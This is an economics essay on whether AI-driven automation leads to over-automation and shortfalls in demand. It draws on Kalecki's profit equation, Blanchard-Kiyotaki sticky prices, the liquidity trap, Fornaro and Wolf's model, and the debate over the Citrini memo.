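The entrant considers only its own profit. If the price is above marginal cost and all firms sell the same product, too many tend to enter. In a simple market with a straight-line demand curve, where firms choose how much to produce, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. The waste is more modest than those numbers suggest. It is 7.8% of the most that the market could be worth to buyers and sellers before set-up costs in the first case, and 3.8% in the second.

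If firms take the price as given, price equals marginal cost and the term for stolen business is zero. The number of firms that enter is then efficient, even though each new firm takes sales from the others. So judging whether an incumbent's loss of sales to a rival is inefficient requires evidence on margins.

Mankiw and Whinston assume that customers' incomes don't change, so their results don't directly cover sales lost because customers are poorer. But the same rule applies to valuing lost output. In the March model, firms sell no fewer units when spending falls, so there is no lost margin to count.

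Radio is at the other extreme, because a station's costs don't depend on how many people listen. When a new station draws listeners away from an old one, nearly all the revenue the old one loses is lost profit. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used data from 135 American metropolitan areas in one of the first attempts to measure the resulting inefficiency. A new station can also offer variety or cheaper advertising, and these benefits have to be weighed against the business it takes.

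Market power is therefore a reason to worry about different industries than Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do. In their model, over-automation is worst where many firms compete. Margins are usually thinnest in those industries and widest where one or two companies dominate, so a lost sale tends to do society the most harm where the model predicts the least over-automation.

### The big push

The ten factories that could prosper only together are the best-known case in which spending by one firm's workers does create a real gain for other firms. *Industrialization and the big push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) formalizes the idea in a model that depends on market power. The factories in the model have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, and they sell at a price above marginal cost. When customers become richer, a factory sells more units at the same price and earns a margin on each,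 so it benefits from the prosperity that other factories create.

Even with those margins, the spillover isn't enough to keep a country poor. In the simplest version of the model, a factory that would lose money on its own also reduces national income, and building ten of them multiplies the loss. A poverty trap requires a further mechanism, and Murphy and colleagues offer three. In one, factories have to pay higher wages than workers can earn by making things at home.

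In an invented country with 1,000 workers, people divide their spending equally among ten goods. A worker at home makes one unit and sells it for $1. A factory needs 35 workers before it can produce anything. Each additional worker makes two units, but the factory has to pay every worker, including the first 35, $1.20.

If only one factory opens, the country's income is still close to $1,000, so the factory can sell only about 100 units. It needs about 85 workers to make them, and their wages come to $102, so it loses money. If factories open for all ten goods, the 1,000 workers make 1,300 units, which sell for $1,300. Wages come to $1,200, and each factory earns a profit of $10. Each factory's workers spend most of their wages on the other nine factories' products, but no factory takes that into account when it decides whether to open.

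The incentives in the layoff model mirror those in the big push. But there, extra spending leads firms to produce more goods, each worth more than it costs to make. In the March model, extra spending raises the price of a fixed quantity of goods, so the owners would gain just as much, but at their customers' expense.

The simplest version of the big push model also makes it hard to argue the reverse, that automation lowers total spending. If the lone factory could hire people at $1, it would need 85 workers to make the 100 units that 100 people had made by hand. It would earn about $15, and national income would rise because the other 15 workers would make something else. The model assumes full employment, and under that condition a profitable labour-saving investment increases total spending even though it eliminates work.

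### The defence from frictions

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas can reply that real economies don't adjust this smoothly, and version 4 accordingly limits its claim about general equilibrium to economies with adjustment frictions. The cancellation requires prices to fall until somebody buys what the displaced workers no longer buy, and it is complete only if those workers find other productive work. If the café keeps its price at $12 and sends a waiter home, customers save nothing and the waiter's time is wasted.

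Economic theory supports this reply. Bruce Greenwald and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1986 that even where prices do fall, the fall can cause inefficiency as well as hardship if people can't insure themselves or borrow freely.

Displaced workers may also take longer to find new jobs than in the past. Boston University's press release *New BU Research Reveals an “AI Layoff Trap”* (June 2026) says Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect these workers to end up in worse jobs because AI may adapt to newly created jobs faster than people can move into them. Earlier machines couldn't do this. The power loom, for example, replaced weavers but couldn't compete with them for jobs on the railways.

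If AI also takes the new jobs, η could stay low for a long time, and the idle labour in the example would be a lasting problem. But this concern is about the labour market, and it would be just as serious if the displaced workers had never bought anything from their employers' rivals.

The release also repeats the argument that the problem would be larger in a model with many sectors. Adding sectors increases lost sales, but it makes the total loss larger only if waiters and mechanics become idle along with the clerks. In the seven-firm example, workers spend half their income in other industries, so the step from 35% to 65% also reduces sales in those industries by 0.105. If prices there are flexible, other customers save that 0.105 too, and the total is still −0.15.

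With frictions, automation can therefore still cause a real loss, but the size of that loss depends mainly on how long people stay out of work, not on how far sales first fall. Suppose that two towns have the same employers and the same layoffs, and that displaced clerks cut their spending equally in the first month. In one town, businesses are short of staff, and the clerks and any waiters who lose their jobs find work within weeks. In the other, they are still looking two years later. The model's formula, applied to that first month, would give the same tax for both towns, even though almost all of the waste is in the second.

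The price adjustment is also easier in one industry than in all of them. In the example, going from 35% to 65% lowers prices by about 6%. A single industry can absorb that while customers spend what they save on other things. Prices would have to fall by 6% everywhere only if total spending in the economy fell relative to output, which depends on what firms' owners do with the wages they no longer pay.

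## Where the unpaid wages go, and Kalecki's paradox of costs

Every dollar of the clerk's old wage still goes to somebody, whether the insurer's owners, its policyholders or the software vendor. After paying tax, they can consume, invest or save the money. Economists use "investment" only for new buildings, equipment and software, and for additions to stocks of goods. An insurer that leaves its profit in the bank is saving, and so is a shareholder who buys existing shares with her dividend, because the money only passes to the previous owner. The money creates work again once somebody spends it on newly produced goods or services.

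Some owners spend more when their shares rise, before any dividend arrives. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, believes that stock-market wealth has so far done more than companies' investment in AI to support US spending, and that both are fragile.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) estimates how far such spending makes up for lost wages. For each dollar of AI rents (income that goes to AI's owners), shareholders add 1.6 cents to demand and higher pay across the wider workforce adds 0.5 cents, while losses among exposed workers subtract 2.5 cents, leaving a gap of 0.36 cents. If AI rents reached 10% of GDP, demand would fall short by less than 0.04% of GDP, and under other assumptions about pay the gap becomes a surplus. The gap is tiny largely because exposed workers lose so little per dollar of rents,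 whereas the clerk lost 83 cents for every dollar her employer gained.

### When the supplier is abroad

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model AI as an input that a country imports from a foreign monopolist. In their model, everyone who loses a job finds another, so the country is never short of demand. It can still become poorer, because firms that buy AI ignore both the effect on wages and the loss of their fees to another country.

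In the clerk's case, whether the country gains depends on the vendor's price. Her work used to earn the country $4,000 a month. Suppose she now produces $1,500 a month in her part-time job, and the insurer pays a foreign vendor $1,000 and saves $3,000. The country then earns $4,500. But if the vendor has no competitors and charges $3,900, the insurer still buys because it saves $100, and the country earns only $1,600. The country gains only if the fee is below $1,500, the value of what the clerk produces elsewhere. If a domestic vendor charged $3,900, most of the fee would stay in the country as profit.

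Athey and Scott Morton find that the monopolist typically charges the most that firms will pay. That limit falls as more firms adopt AI, because firms can then hire displaced workers back at lower wages.

Whether the fee also reduces demand at home depends on what the foreign vendor's owners do with it. The spending returns if they buy the country's exports, but it may not if they buy its bonds. Money can't leave the world economy, so globally the fee has to end up as somebody's consumption, investment or saving.

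### The Citrini memo and its critics

National accountants divide an economy's output by who buys it:

Y = C + I + G + NX

Output (Y) equals household consumption (C) plus investment (I), government purchases (G) and net exports (NX), which are exports minus imports. It also equals total income, since every sale is income to someone. The equation is an identity, meaning it holds by definition, even in a slump.

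Much of the argument over Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is about whether its story violates this identity. The memo, which Citrini offered as a scenario rather than a prediction, begins with layoffs in early 2026 that raise profits and share prices, while output per hour grows faster than at any time since the 1950s. Displaced office workers then cut their spending. One product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver, and people like her push down pay in the jobs they move into. Companies that sell to consumers lose business and buy more AI to protect their margins, which leads to more layoffs.

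Citrini calls this a feedback loop "with no natural brake". In the memo's scenario, the United States is in recession by mid-2027. By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, share prices are 38% below their peak, and the labour share has dropped from 56% to 46% in four years. Yet the largest cloud companies are still spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for the resulting output, which appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

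Albrecht replies that there is no such thing. If a cluster of chips does the work of 10,000 people, its owners receive the revenue and either consume or save it. A lower labour share moves income to capital without destroying any. He adds that the memo's data-centre boom is a huge source of demand, and that GDP can't rise while every kind of spending falls.

This rules out Ghost GDP as the memo describes it. The memo also contradicts itself by saying in 2028 that "the output is still there", a year after two quarters of falling GDP. But the identity doesn't rule out the recession. When consumption falls and nothing replaces it, output and income fall together and remain equal. Albrecht reaches a reassuring conclusion by assuming that owners' savings finance new investment, which is a claim about behaviour and doesn't follow from the identity.

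The investment boom is also small compared with the shift in income. Albrecht puts US output at $28 trillion, so a ten-point fall in the labour share moves $2.8 trillion a year from wages to profits. If workers cut spending by 80 cents for each dollar they lose and owners spend 30 cents of each dollar they gain, as in the clerk's town, consumption falls by $1.4 trillion. In the memo, cloud companies spend $600 billion to $800 billion a year on data centres. But *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply by the large trading firm Citadel Securities, puts AI investment at $650 billion a year already in February 2026. Only an increase in investment can offset a new fall in consumption, and on these figures the increase is at most $150 billion, about a tenth of the fall.

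Citrini's own example supports the same conclusion. A company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI budget from $5 million to $20 million, so AI suppliers receive half of the lost wages. The other $15 million goes to owners or customers, and the memo doesn't cover what they do with it. Elsewhere the memo describes every dollar saved on staff as going into AI, in which case total spending wouldn't fall in the first round.

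Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, agrees that people who lose from AI will spend less, but argues that large productivity gains would lower prices and raise real incomes for everyone else, who would spend more. He can't think of a case in which technological disruption caused an economic crisis, and points out that the 1990s tech boom led to a recession only when it ended. The one exception he allows is that losers with heavy debts might have to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He sees no evidence of this, although the memo relies heavily on $13 trillion of home mortgages.

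Krugman's argument works best when companies pass their cost savings on to customers as lower prices. If a few companies keep the savings as profit, the argument holds only if those companies or their owners spend the money. Shearing (2026), in *On that AI “doom loop”*, makes the same point about savings passed on to customers and also describes the case in which the argument fails. If a small number of technology firms earned the gains and tried to save them, demand and income could fall across the economy. He expects governments to respond by taxing those profits and spending the money.

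Citadel Securities relied mostly on data. Unemployment was 4.28%, job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year, and the share of people using AI at work every day was steady. A week earlier, its strategist Frank Flight had argued in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* (2026) that the more immediate danger was inflation, partly because of AI investment. Citadel Securities also suggested that mass automation would bid up the price of computing power until people were cheaper for some tasks, a limit on automation that the memo does not include.

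The figures show that no spiral was under way in February 2026. Citrini agreed, ending its memo by telling readers that the feedback loops had not begun. Citadel Securities' more useful contribution is its list of conditions for a lasting contraction: labour income falls, and investment, government transfers and foreign demand don't rise to compensate. The list omits only owners' consumption. Later in the note, Citadel Securities sets much stricter conditions, including "near-total labor substitution", which the identity doesn't require, since a moderate shift in income is enough if nobody spends the difference.

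Academic economists were less certain than these replies suggest. The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports a poll on a narrower claim, that an AI productivity boom would reduce the share prices of firms with many office workers. Weighted by confidence, 61% of responses were uncertain, 29% disagreed and 10% agreed.

### Say's law

Several critics appealed to Say's law, named after the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say. It holds that supply creates its own demand, because producing something gives the producer the means to buy something else. *The Citrini effect* (2026) describes how David Ricardo used it against Thomas Malthus in the early nineteenth century, when British industry was booming and workers were visibly unemployed. Ricardo accepted that one industry could produce too much, but not that all of them could at once.

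In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen applies the law to AI. If AI produces far more, it generates the income to buy the extra output, and prices fall until people can afford it. Otherwise, Cowen asks, where would AI companies' revenue come from? He also expects people to spend heavily on remarkable new products, and he cites the Pigou effect, in which falling prices make people's savings worth more and so encourage them to spend.

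His question about revenue has an answer in Citrini's example, where the AI suppliers' extra $15 million comes from payroll savings. Businesses can spend more on AI while spending less overall. Falling prices also raise the real value of debts as well as savings, which makes Krugman's exception relevant again.

Finviz, a financial website, quotes another critic, Gerard MacDonell of Front Harbor Macro Research, as saying that income "must accrue to someone, who is likely to spend it". Accounting guarantees that someone receives the income, but whether they spend it is a matter of psychology. Kotlikoff illustrates the difference in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* with Joe, who produces shoes, and Sally, who produces pizza. If they fail to trade, Joe keeps his shoes and, "by default", demands them himself. Supply still equals demand, but neither has what they wanted, and next time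 both may pick berries instead of making shoes and pizza.

National accountants treat Joe's shoes in the same way. They count goods that a firm makes but can't sell as the firm's own investment in inventory, so the identity still holds. Suppose an economy without government or trade produces 100. People consume 82, and firms invest the remaining 18. Then income shifts towards people who save more, and consumption drops from 82% of income to 80%. Firms still want to invest 18, so goods worth 2 go unsold. In the accounts, investment is 20 and equals saving, but firms didn't want the extra inventory, so they cut production.

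Lower production means lower income, so people save less. Income stops falling at 90, where 20% of income is again 18. The attempt to save an extra 2 has reduced output by 10 and left total saving unchanged.

Classical economists regarded saving as a form of spending because they expected savers' money to reach firms that would invest it. John Maynard Keynes and the Polish economist Michał Kalecki independently objected, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, that firms decide how much to invest and invest little when they expect weak profits. A central bank may be able to close the gap between saving and investment by cutting interest rates. *The Citrini effect* accepts that owners who hoarded their cash could cause a general glut, but adds that GDP would then fall instead of surging, and that AI companies seem desperate for money to build data centres.

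In this example, saving falls along with income, which limits the downturn. A spiral would need another mechanism, which Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, tries to supply with a model in which weak sales squeeze margins and so speed up automation. In the model, the labour share holds up if new tasks for people appear fast enough. Otherwise it settles at a lower level or, when AI improves very quickly, falls to zero.

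The explosive case is not convincing. In Chen's equations, margins come under pressure only when sales are lower than firms expected, so the pressure ends once firms learn to expect weak sales. The stability condition in the printed proof also has the wrong sign for the result, because under that condition wider adoption of AI makes the economy more stable. Chen redefines Ghost GDP as the growth of output minus the growth of labour income. This can be measured, but it is positive whenever the labour share is falling, even in a boom.

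### Kalecki's equation

Kalecki's theory shows what a shift from wages to profits does when owners don't change their spending. Leave out government and trade again. On the income side, output consists of wages and profits. On the spending side, it consists of workers' consumption, capitalists' consumption and investment. If workers spend all they earn, their consumption equals wages, and subtracting both from their own side leaves

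profits = capitalists' consumption + investment

Critics often call this a tautology. *The realisation of profits and financial instability* (2020) responds that it has the same behavioural content as Keynes's theory of saving and investment. That content is a claim about which side causes the other. Capitalists can decide to spend more this month but not to earn more, because their earnings depend on what other people buy.

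Suppose that capitalists spend 40 in total on consumption and investment, and that wages are 60% of output. Profits must then be 40. Since profits are the other 40% of output, output is 100. Now every firm cuts its wage costs until wages are 50% of output. Capitalists still spend 40, so profits are still 40, but profits are now half of output. Output therefore falls to 80, and wages fall from 60 to 40.

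The paradox of costs is that any single firm would raise its profit by cutting wages, but when all firms do it, their total profits don't change. The single firm gains because its own workers buy few of its products.

Kalecki (1968), in *The Marxian equations of reproduction and modern economics*, traces the mechanism by dividing production into three departments, which make investment goods, capitalists' consumer goods and workers' consumer goods. The table combines the first two, which both sell to capitalists.

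| | Wage share 60% | Wage share 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Goods for capitalists: output | 40 | 40 |
| Wages | 24 | 20 |
| Profits | 16 | 20 |
| Goods for workers: output | 60 | 40 |
| Wages | 36 | 20 |
| Profits | 24 | 20 |
| Total output | 100 | 80 |
| Total profits | 40 | 40 |

Firms that make workers' goods can't profit from their own employees as a group, since those employees only return the wages the firms have paid. Their profit comes from workers in the rest of the economy, who spend 24 before the cut and 20 after it. The cut therefore shifts 4 in profit from café owners to the makers of machines and yachts. *Some Intuition on the Profit Equation, Courtesy of Kalecki*, by heteconomist, describes the reverse case, in which capitalists grow more optimistic and order more machines, machine-builders hire, their workers spend their pay, and profits rise at firms that sell to workers.

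The result is the same if machines cause the fall in the wage share and pay per worker doesn't change, although more people lose their jobs. The wage bill falls from 60 to 40, so a third of jobs are lost. Half of these are lost because machines have taken over the work, and the other half because firms have too few customers to need the workers.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, get the same result from a modern model. In the model, workers spend all they earn, and capitalists' income doesn't change if the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed. In their illustration, AI raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43%. Output must then fall to 40/43 of its old level, a drop of 7%, although the economy could produce 10% more than before. They call this a paradox of productivity, because even firms that automate can end up selling less.

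### When investment responds

In Kalecki's example, firms keep investing the same amount while their sales fall by a fifth. In *Demand, Real Wages and Economic Growth* (1981), Bob Rowthorn let investment depend partly on how much of their capacity firms use, which makes the paradox stronger.

Suppose that capitalists' spending consists of a fixed 20 plus investment equal to a fifth of output. At a wage share of 60%, output is 100 and profits are 40, as before. If the wage share falls to 50%, weaker sales lead firms to invest less, which weakens sales further. Output settles at 67 and profits at 33, so the firms' attempts to raise their own profits have reduced total profits by a sixth.

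The over-automation model of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas needs a result like this one. In Kalecki's original version, workers bear the whole loss, so firms as a group have no reason to want less automation.

Amit Bhaduri and Stephen Marglin (1990), in *Unemployment and the Real Wage*, objected that firms also care how much profit they make on each sale. A lower wage share widens margins and may encourage investment even when sales are weak. The outcome depends on which influence is stronger. The table adds this effect of margins to Rowthorn's version, with the wage share again falling from 60% to 50%.

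| Extra investment for each point added to the profit share | Output (was 100) | Total profits (were 40) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.4 | 80 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 90 | 45 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1.3 | 110 | 55 |

An economy is wage-led if a lower wage share reduces output, and profit-led if it increases output. The dividing line here is 1.0. Between 0.4 and 1.0, the economy is wage-led, but a lower wage share still raises owners' profits. A country can also be profit-led because lower labour costs help it to export.

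Özlem Onaran and Giorgos Galanis (2012), in *Is Aggregate Demand Wage-Led or Profit-Led?*, estimated these effects for the large economies of the G20. In each, a lower wage share reduced consumption by more than it raised investment. Exports made demand profit-led in some countries, including China and Canada. But countries can't all gain exports at each other's expense, and Onaran and Galanis calculated that a one-percentage-point fall in the wage share everywhere would reduce world output by 0.36%.

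Other economists dispute both the signs and the method. Nelson Barbosa-Filho and Lance Taylor (2006), in *Distributive and Demand Cycles in the US Economy*, studied how the wage share and output move together over time and concluded that the United States was profit-led. Such evidence is hard to interpret because output per worker rises early in a recovery, as firms make fuller use of their existing staff. The wage share is then low just before output grows strongly, even if the wage share has no effect on demand. Robert Blecker (2016), in *Wage-Led versus Profit-Led Demand Regimes*, suggested that economies may be profit-led in the short run and wage-led over longer periods.

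Peter Skott's criticism in *Weaknesses of 'Wage-Led Growth'* (2017) matters most for automation. The wage share is an outcome, and its effect on demand depends on what changed it. Weaker unions and better machines could both lower it by a percentage point, but only the machines give firms something new to buy. Past estimates mix such causes, so they are a poor guide to AI. They do suggest that the effect is smaller than in the simple models. Output falls by about 2% for each point the wage share loses in Kalecki's example, and by slightly more in Fornaro and Wolf's. Both figures are around six times the estimate for the world economy.

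### What the paradox assumes

The paradox assumes spare capacity and firms that respond to weak sales by producing less. Suppose instead that prices fall freely. Capitalists still spend 40, wages drop from 60 to 40, and total spending drops from 100 to 80. If prices also drop by a fifth, firms sell everything they sold before. Capitalists get 50 units of goods for the same 40 dollars, and workers get 50 instead of 60. The workers' loss is then a transfer to capitalists, with no loss of output. Cowen's case depends on this adjustment. Spare capacity also matters when wages rise, because higher wages can increase output only if there are idle people and equipment to produce it.

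The assumption that investment doesn't respond is the hardest to defend for AI, since firms can't automate without buying computing power, software and power stations. In Kalecki's example, an extra 10 of investment would keep output at 100 after the wage share has fallen to 50%. But that extra investment would have to continue every year, and building booms usually end.

An analysis in Independent Australia maintains that firms add capacity only when they already expect demand to grow, so investment can't be relied on to rise first. In Fornaro and Wolf's model with a fixed real interest rate, automation makes investment more attractive and weak sales make it less so, and the two effects cancel exactly. Ganz, in his newsletter Unpopular Front, cites the economist James Crotty's idea of competitively coerced investment, in which firms spend heavily on a technology they doubt because they fear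 their rivals will get it first. Crotty considered this destructive, and it may well be for the firms' returns, but by Kalecki's equation each firm's reluctant spending adds to other firms' profits while it lasts. Demand would be most at risk once the machines are in place and the orders stop.

Owners might also consume more, unless they already have all they want. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas considers whether owners could reach that point under extreme automation.

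Government borrowing also adds to profits when it funds benefits that the unemployed spend, because firms receive money that no firm paid out in wages. If the government in Kalecki's example borrowed 5 and gave it to displaced workers, profits would be 45 and output would be 90 instead of 80. Existing unemployment insurance does some of this automatically.

The fall in demand also depends on the central bank not acting to offset it. When Fornaro and Wolf assume that the bank keeps everyone employed, the same advance in AI causes a boom, and workers' consumption eventually rises above its starting level even though their share of income is smaller.

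### Why an automation tax does not follow

Kalecki's equation describes an economy in which owners and the government spend too little to employ everyone at the current wage share. It isn't a reason to target automation in particular, because a decline in union membership or a rise in monopoly power would reduce output in the same way, and taxing machines would be an odd response to either.

The paradox also doesn't provide a rate for a Pigouvian tax, because the harm from one more automated task depends on spare capacity and on how everyone else responds. That harm can be large in a slump and zero a year later, once the central bank has restored full employment.

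A tax that stops automation could also forgo the extra output that machines make possible. Suppose, as in the example, that machines lower the wage share from 60% to 50% with pay unchanged, and that output falls from 100 to 80. A tax high enough to stop the automation would return output to 100, with wages of 60 and profits of 40. But with the machines, each unit of output needs only five sixths as much labour. If total spending were high enough to employ the original workforce, and firms had enough equipment, output would be 120. Workers would still earn 60, and owners would earn 60 instead of 40. Part of the owners' gain could go to the workers.

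To reach 120, owners and the government together would have to spend 60, which is 20 more than they spend now. Fornaro and Wolf would seek the extra spending through lower interest rates, supported by employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which make workers cheaper to hire and raise their incomes. A tax on automation becomes more attractive if these measures are unavailable or too weak, and the first limits to examine are those on the central bank.

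## When lost spending becomes lost output: sticky wages and the floor on interest rates

Lost spending reduces output when prices and money wages adjust slowly and interest rates don't fall far enough to make up for it. This slow adjustment, called nominal rigidity, leads the café to send a waiter home instead of charging less for lunch.

Even if every price in the town is stuck, interest rates can still prevent a loss of output. When households spend less, the central bank can cut rates, making borrowing cheaper and saving less rewarding, so that other people buy more houses, cars and machines. The natural interest rate is the real rate (the rate minus expected inflation) at which total spending matches full-employment output. If the central bank can keep the real rate at that level, the economy has no overall shortage of demand.

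The central bank can't always cut interest rates far enough, because people can hold cash, which pays no interest but keeps its face value. Cuts therefore stop being useful once the rate is near zero. This floor applies to the ordinary rate, not the real rate, which is the ordinary rate minus expected inflation. When the ordinary rate is zero, the real rate is −2% if people expect prices to rise by 2% a year, and +2% if they expect prices to fall by 2%. So falling prices, which Albrecht and Cowen rely on to restore demand, can make a shortage worse once the central bank can't usefully cut any further.

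### Why the café keeps its price

Blanchard and Kiyotaki (1987) explained how a restaurant owner with empty tables can lose almost nothing by keeping the old price, even though doing so can cost the economy a lot. In their model, firms have a little market power, and workers earn more than the least they would accept for an extra hour. When demand changes, a firm's most profitable price changes slightly, but profit is nearly flat around that price, so keeping the old one barely reduces profit.

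*Monopolistic Competition, Aggregate Demand Externalities and Real Effects of Nominal Money* (1985), the working paper behind the article, calculates that a firm with typical competition and gently rising costs loses about 0.013% of revenue if it keeps its price unchanged after a 10% change in demand. For a café with sales of $500,000 a year, that is $65, which may be less than the cost of printing new menus.

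If all firms and workers cut their prices and wages together, people's money would buy more, sales would rise and everyone would be better off. But a single café that cuts its price lowers the general price level only very slightly, and other businesses receive nearly all of the benefit. The term "aggregate demand externality" originally referred to this effect of firms' pricing decisions rather than to any effect of their employment decisions.

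Market power alone doesn't produce a slump, because without some cost of changing prices, all wages and prices in the model would move in proportion to demand and output would stay the same. Small costs can have large effects. In one of the working paper's examples, costs of 0.03% of national output are enough to keep wages and prices fixed when the money supply rises by 5%, and the resulting boom is worth 1.8% of output. In less favourable examples, the ratio of benefit to cost is only five to one.

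The theory explains sticky prices better than sticky wages. A worker who ignores a 10% change in the money supply can lose as much as 0.45% of consumption, which Blanchard and Kiyotaki consider too large to be negligible. Later models often base slow wage adjustment on data instead of deriving it from theory. In Fornaro and Wolf's (2026) simulations, for example, money wages fall by only about 0.5% a year when employment is 5% below normal.

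### What an idle hour costs

A sale that a café loses is not all waste, because the waiter has some use for the afternoon. The labour wedge is the gap between what an extra hour of work would produce and what that hour costs the worker in time and effort. As a share of output, it is

wedge = 1 − value of the worker's time / value of what the worker would produce

If a waiter's hour of work would produce lunches worth $20 and the waiter values the hour off at $14, the $6 difference is a wedge of 30%. Each dollar of lost output then costs society 30 cents.

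If the wedge is zero, the first dollar of lost spending causes no welfare loss, because the waiter values the free hour as much as the lunches were worth. If output then falls from 100 to 98 while the wedge widens from zero to 4%, the average wedge on the lost output is 2%, so the welfare loss is 2% of 2, or 0.04. If the wedge instead widens from 30% to 34%, the average is 32%, and the same fall in output causes a loss of 0.64, sixteen times as much. Economists would say that lost demand has a first-order welfare cost only when there is already a wedge.

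Suppose automation moves $100 of income from workers, who spend 90 cents of each dollar, to owners, who spend 40 cents. Workers cut their spending by $90 and owners add $40, so demand falls by $50. Firms that can't or won't cut prices produce less, which reduces incomes again. Suppose each dollar of lost output removes another 50 cents of spending, after taxes, benefits and imports absorb the rest. The total fall is then $50 + $25 + $12.50 and so on, or $100, which is a multiplier of 2.

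With idle time worth 70% of what it would have produced, the welfare loss is 30. For each dollar of income that automation moves, the loss is

(0.9 − 0.4) × 2 × 0.3 = $0.30

If idle time were worth nothing, the loss would be the whole 100. Neither figure includes the original transfer of 100 from workers to owners, which is a matter of fairness.

If the central bank cuts interest rates enough to restore full employment, the composition of output changes but its total doesn't fall. Workers still consume 90 less and owners 40 more, but households and firms buy 50 more in houses, cars and equipment. Some waiters have to become builders, which takes time, and workers are still poorer. But the 30 of waste disappears, so there is no longer a demand-based reason to say that firms automated too much.

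### The same missing sales, above the floor and at it

Economists developed the modern account of this externality to explain the slump after 2008, when American households were paying off debt. In *Liquidity Trap and Excessive Leverage*, Korinek and Simsek (2016) modelled an economy of borrowers and lenders in which lending limits suddenly tighten. Borrowers have to repay, so they cut spending, and interest rates must fall to get lenders to spend more. The economy is in a liquidity trap when the floor on rates stops them from falling far enough.

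In a simplified example, half of households are borrowers and half are lenders. Each household's income is 100 at full employment, after allowing for the effort of earning it. At the lowest possible interest rate, each lender will spend 110. If each borrower has to repay 10 and so spends 90, average spending is 100 and everyone keeps a job.

If each borrower has to repay 15, lenders don't spend more to compensate, and average income drops to 95. Borrowers now spend 80 and lenders still spend 110, so average spending is also 95. The extra repayment of 5 makes each borrower 10 poorer but lenders no richer, because each lender receives 5 more in repayments and loses 5 in other income. In this version of the model, lenders could forgive that last 5 and be no worse off.

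When the interest rate is above its floor, additional repayments only lower the rate. Lenders earn less and borrowers pay less, and Korinek and Simsek show that these effects cancel, as the old baker's loss and the customers' saving do. At the floor, the rate can't fall, so incomes fall instead. A borrower's decision that would otherwise only change prices then wastes output. Korinek and Simsek's remedy is to limit borrowing before the crisis and pay the borrowers compensation.

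Farhi and Werning (2016) independently derived a general rule for correcting financial decisions in *A Theory of Macroprudential Policies in the Presence of Nominal Rigidities*. The corrective tax or subsidy on a financial asset depends on how much of an extra dollar its holder would spend on each good, multiplied by the wedge for that good. The correction is zero when the wedges are zero, but some correction is almost always worthwhile when monetary policy can't close them, because people ignore how their later spending affects others when they choose how much to save or borrow.

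These results carry over to automation by analogy. Replacing a worker also moves purchasing power from someone who spends most of it to someone who spends less, and the size of the harm again depends on the difference in the share they spend. However, Farhi and Werning's tools are taxes and limits on financial decisions, which shift wealth towards people who will spend it when jobs are scarce. A tax on machines also changes how firms produce, so their formula can't be used directly to set the rate of that tax.

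A firm that installs AI during a boom may still be using it in the next slump. The effect on demand would then be harmless at first but reduce output later, so an accurate estimate would have to average the expected wedge over the years the AI is in use.

### A slump or a boom from the same technology

The April 2026 paper by Fornaro and Wolf is the most detailed application of these ideas to AI. In their model, production consists of many tasks. People can do all of them and machines can do some, and AI increases the share that machines can do. Machines are cheaper for those tasks, so firms automate all of them, and capital's share of income rises to match.

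The workers save nothing, but owners value wealth for its own sake and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Fornaro and Wolf treat owners as the richest tenth of households, and in the simulations an owner spends only about one cent of each extra dollar of wealth.

With the real interest rate fixed, the model gives Kalecki's result that owners' income stays the same when their share of output rises. Output therefore falls by 7% when that share rises from 40% to 43%. Owners' income stays the same because, at a given interest rate, their consumption and firms' investment depend only on that income, and only one level of it generates enough consumption and investment to sustain itself.

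The table compares the long-run outcomes of three policies, calculated from Fornaro and Wolf's equations and illustrative numbers. Changes are relative to the economy before AI.

| | Rate held fixed | Rate cut to a floor of zero | Full employment, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate on safe bonds | 0.5% | 0% | −0.4% |
| Output | −7% | +2% | +10% |
| Employment | −13% | −6% | 0 |
| Workers' consumption | −12% | −3% | +5% |
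| Owners' income | 0 | +10% | +18% |

With the interest rate held fixed, output per worker rises by about 7% while total output falls by 7%. Workers receive a smaller share of this smaller total.

In Fornaro and Wolf's "paradox of productivity", even firms that automate can end up selling less. This happens when their prices fall by a smaller percentage than total demand. If total demand falls by 7%, a firm that cuts its price by 5% sells about 2% fewer units, while one that cuts its price by 10% sells about 3% more.

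In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, automation cuts the cost of a newly automated task by 23%, so the firms that automate sell about a fifth more units, and only firms that don't automate sell fewer. The strict form of the paradox therefore holds only if AI is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces. Fornaro and Wolf also describe the paradox as a fall in profits, but firms in the model are perfectly competitive and earn nothing beyond the normal return on capital. The loss falls on workers, so the problem differs from the one in the layoff model, where firms reduce one another's profits.

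Under full employment, the boom takes time to reach workers. Firms invest heavily at first, while workers' consumption dips because their share of income falls before productivity rises much. Their consumption recovers only as firms accumulate machines.

In the middle column, an economy stuck at the interest-rate floor still produces more than it did before AI, so its output figures would look healthy. But output grows by 2% instead of 10%, and the loss appears mainly in employment.

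Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump or even calling it the most likely outcome. They acknowledge that their approach is pessimistic because it leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up scientific discovery. If people expected faster growth for years to come, firms would invest more, owners would consume more, and demand could rise.

### Inflation first, the floor later

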